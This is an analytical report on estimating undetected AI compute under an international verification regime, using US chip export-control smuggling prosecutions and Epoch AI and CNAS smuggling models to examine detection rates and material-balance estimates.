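# Estimating undetected compute under an imperfect AI verification regime

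## What hidden compute is and how it can be estimated

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. For the most capable systems, nearly all of it comes from AI chips (also called AI accelerators), which are processors designed for neural network arithmetic. Data centers run thousands of them. Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would restrain AI development by controlling this hardware. Any such agreement needs a verification regime, which is the set of declarations, inspections, monitoring and intelligence that the parties use to check compliance. Negotiators need to know how much hardware could remain hidden even if inspectors find none.

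*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research institute RAND, argues that inspectors can account for chips less intrusively than for electricity, data or algorithms, because electricity has many other uses and data and algorithms take up very little physical space. Chips differ a lot in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report on chip smuggling, bases the conversion on how many 8-bit operations a chip can do per second, which makes sixty A100s (the generation before the H100) equal to 19 H100e. The unit ignores memory and the speed of the links between chips, so two stocks with equal H100e may not be equally useful for training.

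Declared compute is AI hardware whose owner has reported its existence and location to the regime. Hidden compute is AI hardware that the verifying side does not know about and that someone could use to break the agreement. Such hardware counts as hidden even if the owner did not mean to hide it, as when a university forgets to register a cluster.

The amount of hidden compute that matters depends on what the agreement forbids. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which cap the size of a training run, at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. The H100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), the most common kind of AI chip, and can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At 40% of that speed, it does roughly 10²¹ operations in a month. So 5,000 hidden H100s would reach the strictest cap in about six days and the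 loosest in about 17 years.

### Three routes around a limit

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three jobs: finding existing chips, tracking new ones, and monitoring how known chips are used. They credit this division to a draft agreement that Aaron Scher and colleagues published in 2025. Each job corresponds to a way of cheating.

A party can hide existing chips by leaving them out of its declaration. Most of the world's stock would enter the regime through reports that owners file at the start. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to fail first on undeclared chips as the forbidden quantity of compute falls, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings.

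A party can also divert new chips before anyone registers them. Diversion means moving chips out of a lawful supply chain, or out of a known data center, to a user who is not allowed to have them. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a plant able to produce frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build covertly, so for now any new hidden chips would have to come from known factories and their customers. If the regime prevented all diversion, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Otherwise, the hidden stock at any date is the chips owners did not declare at the start, plus later diversions, minus what inspectors have found.

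Declared clusters can also run forbidden training jobs, either for their owners or for customers who rent them. Inspectors know where these chips are and may have physically examined them, but don't know what the chips are running. The chips are not hidden compute in the strict sense, but they do the same forbidden work, and counting missing chips will not reveal them. Renting makes the problem worse because the owner, operator and user may be in three different countries.

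In RAND's version, Baker and colleagues ask a verifier to establish that nobody makes undeclared large-scale use of declared clusters and that no undeclared large clusters exist, where "large" means thousands of high-end chips. They distinguish standalone clusters from clusters inside a known data center, but not old chips from newly diverted ones. The distinction by location matters because an inspector who has visited a building may not have seen every machine in it.

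Baker and colleagues argue that a verification regime is only about as good as its weakest part, because a cheater who fears detection will choose the route where it is least likely. Suppose inspectors would catch 90% of forbidden jobs on declared clusters but only 30% of hidden clusters. A cheater would then hide a cluster and face a 30% chance of being caught. This rule of thumb fails when a party cheats a little on each route and combines the compute. For that case they suggest a safety margin, such as setting the threshold for each part at half the overall limit. Even a good estimate of smuggled chips therefore covers only one route, not the total.

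### Two estimators

One way to estimate hidden compute is to subtract. If *P* is the number of chips that factories have produced and *L* the number that the verifier can locate, the hidden stock *H* is at most

*H* = *P* − *L*

Such a comparison is called a material balance, a term from nuclear material accounting. Koopmanschap and Barten attempt one with Epoch AI's public data. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, leaving 4.5 million untraced. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, and estimate that on the order of a million would remain unaccounted for.

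That million is uncertain because subtracting one large number from another magnifies the errors in both. A 5% mistake in the production count shifts the remainder by about a million chips, as much as the whole estimate. The result also depends on what "located" means. If it means knowing which building a chip is in, and not just which company owns it, some 17 million chips were unlocated, because the facilities that Epoch AI had identified held only 15% of the total. Nearly all of those 17 million were presumably in ordinary commercial use. The remainder also includes broken and retired chips. *P* covers only the kinds of chips the analyst decides to count, and Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics cards. With good production figures, the subtraction gives an upper limit on hidden chips of the kinds it counts, but it doesn't show how many of the missing chips anyone is actually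 hiding.

The other way is to scale up from known cases. Let *D* be the quantity in violations that have come to light, and *r* the detection rate, meaning the share of all past violations, by volume, that has come to light. The total *T* is then

*T* = *D* / *r*

and *T* − *D* remains undetected. If investigators have uncovered 100,000 H100e and *r* is 25%, the total is 400,000, of which 300,000 are still out there. With an *r* of 10% the total would be a million, and with an *r* of 80% only 125,000. Epoch AI works with about this range for smuggling to China: a median of 25% and a 90% interval from 10% to 80%, although a footnote puts the upper end at 60%. Nobody can observe *r* directly, because that would require knowing *T* already, and Epoch AI leans on detection figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. *D* needs correcting as well, since some allegations will prove false and some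 diverted chips never reach the buyer.

Scaling up also fails in the case that worries the negotiator, when inspectors have found nothing. *D* is then zero, and so is the estimate, whatever the detection rate. Judging an empty record requires the detection probability instead, which is the chance that the regime finds a given violation within a stated time. Suppose the negotiator initially sees a 20% chance of a covert project, a secret AI effort that a state runs in breach of the agreement. Suppose also that the regime has a 50% chance of finding such a project within a year and raises no false alarms. After a year without a find, the chance that a project exists falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or about 11%, which is some reassurance but perhaps less than a year of clean inspections would seem to offer.

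An estimated detection rate can be far from the detection probability, so using one as the other can mislead. In a hypothetical case, ten smugglers move 10,000 chips between them. Nine of them each move 100 chips in a single shipment that customs never notices. The tenth moves 700 chips a month for thirteen months, 9,100 in all, until officers open the thirteenth shipment and find the invoices for the other twelve. The detection rate is 91% of chips, but the officers stopped only one of 22 shipments and caught none of the ten smugglers in their first year of business. On this record, the probability of detecting a smuggler within a year looks close to zero.

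Epoch AI makes the same point about real smuggling. It defends a higher detection rate than those for some other illicit trades on the grounds that catching a repeat offender also exposes the earlier deals. This helps an analyst estimate how many chips have leaked, but it helps a verifier much less, because a covert project may need its chips for only a few months, and invoices found after the training run has ended come too late to stop it.

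### The US export controls as a test case

No agreement of this kind is in force, so there are no detection records from one. Most of the available numbers come from the US controls on exports of AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that licenses such exports, introduced controls on advanced computing chips on October 7, 2022, according to its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened them from November 17, 2023. Nvidia developed the H20 chip to comply with the rules, and it was popular in China, but in April 2025 the Commerce Department required a license for it too. Epoch AI reports that the US lifted the H20 restriction in July and that China then restricted imports of the chip. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI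 Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from that January.

The rules now in force are looser about some chips and stricter about who uses them. Under a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on January 15, BIS reviews exports to China of Nvidia's H200, and of comparable or weaker chips, case by case instead of presuming denial. The exporter must certify, among other things, that shipments of the product to China and Macau are no more than half of those to US customers. On May 31, BIS confirmed that sellers of advanced chips need a license for any buyer whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the subsidiary is, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). On November 19, BIS extended the controls to rented computing power. Exporters now need a license if they know that the chips will serve a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives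 companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TechCrunch put that amount at about 750 H100s, as cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licenses too, except for US-headquartered recipients, because BIS sees a risk of diversion there.

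These export controls are the main natural experiment on hidden compute. A government has tried to keep AI chips from buyers who badly want them, the restrictions changed on known dates, and prosecutors and reporters have quantified some of the evasion. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, so smugglers can evidently get chips past a licensing system at scale, though it is harder to apply these numbers to a treaty.

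US export controls on AI chips are unilateral. China never agreed to them, so it has made no declarations to check a chip count against and has no obligation to help the United States find smuggled chips. A treaty would require both declarations and help, which should make smuggling harder for private actors. But a government that decided to break a treaty could use its own intelligence services and state companies to do so. The smuggling cases so far involve brokers, shell companies and cloud firms, so they offer little evidence about how well a state would do.

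Reselling the chips is also legal inside China, as Epoch AI notes, so sellers there can look for customers fairly openly, and reporters can find and count the sellers. A covert project would buy chips for its own use and wouldn't advertise. A detection rate estimated from the gray market is therefore probably too high for a covert project under the same scrutiny.

Treaty inspectors with real access to data centers might find far more than customs officers and journalists have under the export controls. As far as the published rules show, those controls give no inspectors a standing right to enter Chinese data centers. The January 2026 rule relies on laboratory tests in the United States and on what exporters certify about their customers. Correcting for this difference would move Epoch AI's 25% in the opposite direction from correcting for open resale. Nobody has measured the size of either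 correction, so the 25% is a poor guide to what a treaty regime would detect.

What counts as a violation also differs. Before November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent restricted chips in a foreign data center without breaking US rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that a provider of computing capacity ships nothing to the user and so falls outside the export regulations. The law firm finds it unclear whether BIS has the statutory authority to impose every part of the new rule. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes chips rented this way. It also excludes the AI chips that China makes for itself, which a treaty inspector would have to count.

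## Chip smuggling cases from prosecutions and investigations

Much of *D*, the quantity of chips in known violations, comes from criminal cases. In November 2026, the US Commerce and Justice Departments said that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. An indictment contains what prosecutors believe they can prove, so the quantities below are allegations unless a defendant has admitted them.

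### The Supermicro case

The largest case concerns Supermicro (Super Micro Computer), a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang had executives at a company in Southeast Asia ("Company-1") order servers as if for the company's own use. Supermicro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

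Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors give a figure for diversions to China only from late April to mid-May 2025, when they say the group diverted at least $510 million worth. They also say that when auditors came to see Company-1's servers, the real ones had already gone to China, so the true total is probably well above $510 million. An analyst could defend either $510 million or $2.5 billion as this case's contribution to *D*, and any total scaled up from these figures would differ by the same factor of five.

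The defendants allegedly deceived two sets of inspectors. In August 2025 Supermicro's own compliance team counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), but prosecutors say the team was looking at non-working replicas. On December 18, the day before a Commerce Department inspection, a camera recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Prosecutors say Sun then answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

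These visits are the closest thing in the case records to a treaty inspection of declared compute. Counting the machines and reading their labels didn't expose the replicas, but switching on a few at random would have. It was also odd that thousands of AI servers were sitting boxed in a warehouse, since they lose value quickly and a genuine buyer has little reason to leave them unused.

The scheme began around October 2023, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers with*, so it had run for about 26 months by the time of the Commerce inspection. When it announced the charges, the Justice Department did not explain what had first led investigators to the scheme. Sun pleaded guilty in the autumn of 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. EconoTimes reports that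 his plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while Chang remains at large. Supermicro is not a defendant, and said in August that its current senior management had not known of the alleged scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. Sun's plea is good evidence that a conspiracy existed, but it doesn't prove the case against Liaw or establish how many servers reached China.

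### Operation Gatekeeper and Janford Realtor

Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports on October 10, 2025, as part of Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department made public that December. According to the department, Hsu and others "exported and attempted to export" at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that Hsu bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina and shipped them abroad as "adapter modules" and "computer servers". EconoTimes adds that a US warehouse removed Nvidia's markings and relabeled the goods with an invented brand, SANDKYAN.

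Prosecutors separately charged Benlin Yuan, who ran an IT services company in Virginia, and Fanyue "Tom" Gong, who owned a technology company in New York. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025), each man independently conspired with employees of a logistics business in Hong Kong.

Even with an admission, the $160 million may include chips that never reached China. CyberScoop, reporting on Hsu's plea agreement, describes the whole amount as sales to Chinese businesses, but the Justice Department's wording includes attempts.

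The Janford Realtor case is far smaller. Janford was a Tampa company that had never completed a property deal, despite its real estate name, and prosecutors say it bought chips going to China. In November 2025 they charged two US citizens and two Chinese nationals, all living in the United States, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology to China*. Dennis reports that the group exported 400 A100s through Malaysia and Thailand and received $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. Agents stopped a later shipment of 50 H200s.

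At Epoch AI's conversion rate, 400 A100s are about 127 H100e. It would take about 5,200 groups like Janford to reach Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100e. If that estimate is roughly right, most of the chips must have moved through large schemes, and catching many small ones may barely reduce the total.

### Converting the Lui case into chips

Prosecutors usually state quantities in dollars because their evidence is invoices and bank transfers. The case against Greg Lui, owner of the California reseller Earthmade Computer, also includes an itemized order, so the dollar figures can be roughly converted to chip counts.

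A federal grand jury indicted Lui on September 29, 2026, and agents arrested him two days later (Kovar, 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*). Prosecutors accuse him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China in 2023 and 2024. The servers allegedly went first to Malaysia and Singapore, where exports needed no US license, with paperwork that named false end users, and freight forwarders then took them to China. *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the customers allegedly included the Chinese government. If so, a state obtained chips through private smugglers. Lui faces three counts, which no court has yet tested.

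One of his purchase orders covered 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million, as NDTV Profit reported. A standard H100 server holds eight chips. The conversion then takes three steps:

$7.6 million / 27 ≈ $281,500 per server

$300 million / $281,500 ≈ 1,066 servers

1,066 × 8 ≈ 8,500 chips

This implies a price of about $35,000 per chip, including its share of the server's price. It also assumes that the other orders were similar to this one, which there are several reasons to doubt.

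The $7.6 million is what Lui paid a manufacturer, while the $300 million may be closer to what his customers paid him. With a markup of 20%, $300 million would represent about 7,100 chips. The chips weren't all H100s either. The Los Angeles Times reports that the alleged exports included A100s, and Connor (2026), in *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named in alleged $300 million NVIDIA*, adds two models of consumer graphics card. If half the money went on A100s at half the price of an H100, the total would be about 7,000 H100e.

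Kovar also reports a smaller sum, the $176 million that Earthmade received from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. The same calculation gives 5,000 chips for that sum. Most of these corrections lower the estimate, so 8,500 is better treated as a high estimate than a midpoint, at least if $300 million is close to the full value. Even 8,500 chips would be only 1.3% of Epoch AI's estimated total.

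### Cases in Taiwan and Singapore

On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people in connection with 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300, a chip from its newer Blackwell generation. EconoTimes reports that 74 of the servers allegedly entered China. One of the nine worked for Nvidia, according to a December 2026 *New York Times* investigation republished by The Business Times as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. The group allegedly moved the servers by sea, by air and by truck from Hong Kong, but the charges have not been proven.

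At eight chips each, the 74 servers would hold 592 B300s. The newspaper values them at nearly $40 million, or about $540,000 per server, almost twice what Lui paid for each of his. This price difference makes it harder to convert the $510 million in the Supermicro case into a number of chips, because that case involved several kinds. The money would buy about 14,500 H100s at Lui's price or about 7,500 Blackwell chips at the Taiwanese price. The total in H100e changes much less than the number of chips, because each Blackwell chip is more than twice as fast as an H100.

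Singapore's main case may involve more hardware, but where the hardware went is less certain. Prosecutors there have charged Shi Bingzhe, an executive at two companies that bought 917 servers from a supplier called Aperia International. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes as charges brought* reports that the companies bought the servers in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. The wider case now covers five people and six companies. At eight chips per server, 917 servers would hold about 7,300 chips, close to the high estimate for Lui. But prosecutors allege only that Shi's companies had reason to believe the servers were linked to crimes by Aperia. A conviction on those charges would not show that the servers went to China.

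Singapore and the United States have both been prosecuting these schemes, but Singapore says it has received little information from US authorities. Its Ministry of Home Affairs says it has repeatedly asked them about Supermicro since September 2025, and that the company itself has provided "limited cooperation", according to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore's AI chips probe?*. Supermicro says it has engaged with every request.

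### The lag before discovery

Few public accounts include the date when investigators first learned of a scheme, so the table uses the first dated step by the authorities. That step probably came after investigators became suspicious, except in the Singapore case.

| Case | First alleged activity | First dated official step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore servers | May 2024 | Investigation, February 2025 | 9 months |
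| Gatekeeper | October 2024 | Guilty plea, October 2025 | 12 months |
| Supermicro | About October 2023 | Commerce inspection, December 2025 | 26 months |
| Lui | 2023 | Indictment, September 2026 | 33 to 45 months |

The Taiwanese scheme must have surfaced fairly fast, because Nvidia only unveiled the B300 in March 2025, 17 months before the indictment.

For the schemes in the table, then, the true time to discovery is probably shorter than the gaps suggest, but across all schemes it could well be longer. The US controls date from October 2022, so by December 2026 no gap could be longer than about 50 months. If a scheme began in 2025 and takes three years to surface, it won't enter the record until 2028. Because the table is missing these slow discoveries, a simple average of its four gaps would be a poor estimate of the expected time to discovery for a new scheme.

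Still, even detection as quick as the shorter gaps would be too slow to enforce the strictest proposed training cap, which 8,500 H100s would reach within days. Over the 26 months of the Supermicro case, the same chips would perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations. That is a fifth of the loosest cap, so detection at that pace could perhaps keep a project of that size below it.

Some of the delay occurs because people who have evidence have no reason to act on it. Soon after Lui's 27 servers reached Kuala Lumpur, one of his alleged co-conspirators emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone on to China, according to the Los Angeles Times. Malaysia did not restrict re-exports of advanced US AI chips until July 2025, as Tom's Hardware notes, so the official may have seen nothing illegal. Under a treaty that required members to report such transfers, the email could have exposed the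 scheme long before the indictment.

It is harder to learn from these cases which detection methods work, because prosecutors rarely disclose how an investigation began. In one exception, the Commerce Department says it opened an inquiry into Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company, in 2024 after the department's monitoring systems flagged suspicious activity. In the other cases, the first lead could have been a bank report, an informant, an intercepted message or a customs check. The source matters for designing a verification regime because a treaty might provide more of some kinds of leads and fewer of others.

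### Nvidia's checks

Nvidia requires buyers of high-end servers to certify where and how they will use the machines and to undergo in-person inspections, according to The Business Times. In the spring of 2025, four Nvidia executives told Gregory Allen, then a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that the company checked where customers were incorporated, who was backing them, whether they had Chinese owners and whether they had enough electricity to run the chips. Allen recalls them claiming that these checks made smuggling impossible.

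Singaporean police arrested three men in February 2025 over suspected diversion of AI chips. Later that year, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He argued that the servers were too big and heavy to move illegally, and that smugglers would lose access to Nvidia's repairs and parts. The Taiwanese indictment includes a text message about moving the heavy machines: "Please ask the driver to prepare a forklift, electric preferred".

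Nvidia has a better argument in a case that US prosecutors announced within two weeks of the Supermicro charges. Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company and send them to China through Thailand, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle Artificial*. Nvidia said its diligence process had turned the buyers away and that they received no GPUs from Nvidia, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case Linked To*. After Lui's arrest, Nvidia added that its work with law enforcement had led to prosecutions.

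If Nvidia's account is right, its checks stop some smugglers, but nobody can calculate a success rate from this because the buyers who got through are the ones Nvidia didn't notice. The Supermicro case also suggests that Nvidia could vet its immediate customer thoroughly and still miss a fake end user. That customer was an established American manufacturer, and prosecutors accuse one of its founders of helping to invent the end user.

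The *New York Times* investigation finds that Nvidia puts few resources into complying with US export laws. About three dozen of its 42,000 employees work on compliance, and since 2022 the company has spent more on lobbying in Washington than on expanding that team. At times it also did business with companies on its own block list. Daniel Newman, who runs the technology analysis firm Futurum Group, puts more of the responsibility on the government. He says Nvidia was growing very fast in an industry where "checking the box was sufficient", and that regulators need to say exactly what they want.

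On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said that it would appoint a chief compliance officer and require chip buyers outside the United States to run software that reports where their servers are. This could catch the kind of deception alleged in the Supermicro case, since a serial number label alone can't send a location report. Smugglers would presumably try to disable the software or fake its reports. But if a server stopped reporting, an inspector would at least have a date and a serial number to ask about.

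### What the case records leave out

The same newspaper also matched serial numbers in Chinese regulatory filings with manufacturers' records and traced nearly 400 AI servers in China to three companies, according to DNA India's *Nvidia Chip Scandal*. At eight chips each, that is about 3,200 chips. Records from Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, show that the warranties on most of the H100 and H200 servers began between March 2024 and August 2025. One of the three companies had bought 28 Blackwell servers for nearly $15 million, almost the same price per server as in the Taiwan case. It is unclear how its supplier obtained them. Supermicro made some of the 400 servers, so some may also be part of the schemes that prosecutors have described, and adding all 400 to the prosecutors' figures could count those servers twice.

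This method finds only servers that their owners have listed in public filings. Prosecutions have a similar bias. Most defendants in the US cases lived in the United States, and the cases against them draw on evidence from US companies, bank records and shipping documents. A smuggling operation with no one in the United States would leave less for American investigators to find, and they would struggle to arrest anyone they identified, as with Chang, who lives in Taiwan and is still free.

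Dennis adds up the Supermicro, Lui, Gatekeeper and Janford cases and gets about $974 million. He notes that the figures measure different things, including servers that reached China, attempted exports and wire transfers. At Lui's price per chip, the sum would be worth about 28,000 H100s, or 4% of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling into China. Counting everything that Company-1 bought, instead of the $510 million, raises the total to about 84,000 H100s, or 13%. If Epoch AI's estimate is roughly right, at least 87% of the smuggled computing power was not part of these four cases.

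## Models that scale known smuggling up to a total

Three groups have tried to estimate how many smuggled chips prosecutors and reporters have missed. All of them used Monte Carlo simulation, which suits calculations with uncertain inputs. The analyst gives each input a range and decides which values in it are more likely. A computer then picks a random value for each input, does the calculation, and repeats this many thousands of times. The middle answer is the median, and dropping the lowest and highest 5% of answers leaves a 90% interval. This interval doesn't account for the chance that the analyst's ranges are wrong.

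Epoch AI's April 2026 model estimates the total twice, once starting from diversion and once from resale inside China. Epoch AI reasons that every smuggled chip goes through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree. If a Chinese company imports chips through its own shell company, the model counts the handover from the shell company as the resale.

### Scaling up from diverted chips

Epoch AI lists twelve smuggling cases from indictments and press reports, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The smallest involves a college student and six A100s. The two largest, Supermicro with 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed with 111,000, make up 89% of the H100e total.

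The Megaspeed figure counts chips that are unaccounted for. Press reports said that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may be in China, but the gap alone doesn't show that. Epoch AI is more cautious about the Gatekeeper case, where it counts only the 1,776 chips that it believes reached China, based on the plea deal. At the price Lui paid, the $160 million in that case would buy about 4,600 chips.

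The simulation then discounts the allegations. For Supermicro it assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China, because the indictment says that most of Company-1's orders did. For Megaspeed it assumes anything from zero to 50,000 chips. It also multiplies the whole list by an accuracy factor, with a median of 80% and a 90% interval from 61% to 94%. Taking the middle of each range gives

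(141,000 × 0.75 + 111,000 × 0.5 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 153,000 H100e

where the 30,000 covers the ten smaller cases. The discounts therefore remove almost half of the alleged quantity before any scaling up begins.

The last step is to divide by the detection rate. If investigators had confirmed exactly 150,000 H100e (an invented figure), a detection rate of 10% would imply a total of 1.5 million, 25% would imply 600,000, and 80% would imply about 190,000. Epoch AI's simulation of diversion gives a median of 530,000, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The invented example has almost the same spread even though it assumes no uncertainty about the cases, so nearly all of the width of Epoch AI's interval comes from the detection rate, and a verdict in the Supermicro trial would hardly narrow it.

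Epoch AI's main text puts the upper end of the detection rate at 80%, but its footnote puts it at 60%. Using 60% would raise the lowest total in this example from 190,000 to 250,000. The highest total, which matters more to a negotiator worried about hidden chips, would stay the same.

### Where the 25% comes from

Epoch AI based its choice partly on detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It considers these crimes closer comparisons to chip smuggling than the drug trade, because chip smuggling also involves financial fraud.

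The comparison with tax is weak partly because a tax authority can audit a random sample of returns to see how much evasion its ordinary work misses, while nobody has a random sample of chip buyers. Tax inspectors also work in their own country, whereas smuggled chips end up where American investigators have little access. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) reports that Chinese law and a US–China agreement limit what BIS can investigate inside China. The agency had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. This suggests a detection rate below 25%. But a few huge schemes seem to account for most of the volume, and they are probably easier to notice, which would push the rate up.

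A treaty could provide the missing random sample for declared data centers. If inspectors picked some at random and counted their chips, they would learn how much diversion from these sites the other methods had missed. This would not help with chips that nobody had declared.

### Counting sellers in China

Epoch AI summarizes most of the press reporting on the open resale market in China. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors online and contacted 25 of them, many of whom were getting dozens of chips a month. A month later the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips and spoke to 11. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000.

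*The Information* reported a larger deal, in which a broker calling himself William arranged a $120 million order for 2,400 H100s, big enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia. Grunewald and Fist add that the broker rented space in a Malaysian data center to hold the chips in case inspectors came, and that the chips went on to China some weeks later.

The *Financial Times* gave the largest figure, reporting in July 2025 that smugglers had sold over $1 billion worth of chips in China between April and July. One seller, Gate of the Era, reportedly handled almost $400 million of that. Epoch AI estimates that $1 billion in sales represents about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e, assuming 55% were B200s, a Blackwell chip.

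Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also searched three Chinese online marketplaces for sellers and found 57 listings for servers and 75 for single graphics cards. Among sellers who stated their stock, the average was 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. Applying those averages to every listing gives a total of 98,400 chips. They call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Some listings must be fakes, and large buyers are likely to deal directly with suppliers further up the chain.

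The resale model multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. Grunewald and Fist put the number of vendors in 2024 between 38 and 150, roughly half to double the *Journal*'s count, and sales between 17 and 1,000 chips per vendor per month. Epoch AI uses nearly the same ranges for that year. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips per vendor per year, which gives a total of about 120,000 chips.

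The sales figure has much less evidence behind it than the vendor count. Grunewald and Fist's tally of news reports suggests an average of 200 chips per vendor per year, which is the bottom of their range. At that average, 75 vendors would sell 15,000 chips, an eighth of the midpoint estimate. They extend the range upward because reporters had found single deals of 2,000 to 4,800 chips, though they also say that reporters tend to cover larger orders. Most of the estimated total depends on a judgment about how typical the big sellers are.

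For 2025, Epoch AI widens its range for the number of vendors to between 20 and 200, because reporters had published fewer counts. For the months when the US restricted the H20, it allows a few vendors to sell at rates of up to 40,000 chips a year. That limit is high enough to include Gate of the Era, whose $400 million would correspond to roughly 9,600 chips in one quarter. The model varies each vendor's sales separately and also moves the whole market up or down. If all vendors varied independently, high and low sellers would cancel out and the interval would be too narrow.

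Finally, Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips go through such vendors and brokers, with a 90% interval from 57% to 96%, and scales up to account for the rest. Its estimate for the resale side is 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. As a check, four quarters of sales at the pace reported by the *Financial Times* would amount to 176,000 H100e, a little over a third of Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. The newspaper gave a minimum, so the gap doesn't refute the model, but it does show how much of the total is extrapolation.

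The 82% share for the open market is also doubtful. Epoch AI supports it partly by noting that every known diversion case went through middlemen, but reporters are less likely to discover chips that a buyer imports directly, because there is no seller to interview. If only 57% of chips went through the open market, the same vendor evidence would imply a total 44% higher. If a treaty led China to ban resale, the open market would shrink or go underground, and analysts would largely lose this method.

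### How averaging narrows the interval

Epoch AI's headline figure of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million, combines the two sides. The simulation draws one total from each side and averages them, giving more weight to diversion. The combined interval is narrower than either side's because the average is extreme only if both draws are extreme in the same direction, which is less common than one extreme draw.

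A rough reconstruction shows how much this matters. It uses a bell curve on a logarithmic scale for each method's result and gives diversion 60% of the weight, which is a guess. Averaging independent draws from the two curves gives a median of about 660,000 and an interval from 290,000 to 1.5 million, very close to the published result. Assuming instead that only one method is right, and using the diversion result in 60% of runs and the resale result in the other 40%, gives a median of about 590,000 and an interval from 190,000 to 1.9 million.

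Averaging the two estimates makes sense if their errors are separate and tend to cancel. This is partly true, since the biggest unknown is the detection rate in the diversion estimate and sales per vendor in the resale estimate. But both estimates rely on press reports, and if reporters have generally overstated the trade, both totals are too high and averaging won't fix it. The published interval is therefore probably somewhat too narrow. The median is also higher than a weighted average of 530,000 and 700,000. Epoch AI explains that both distributions have a long tail of high values, which pulls the averaged draws upward.

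### Why three similar estimates are weak confirmation

Grunewald and Fist's full 2024 model also includes a second route, in which smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts. The model assumes between one and ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting at least 40% of them. Grunewald and Fist gave only a 20% chance that this had happened alongside the smaller-scale trade. That now looks low, because the two cases that dominate Epoch AI's list both involve large buyers that dealt directly with Nvidia or a server maker.

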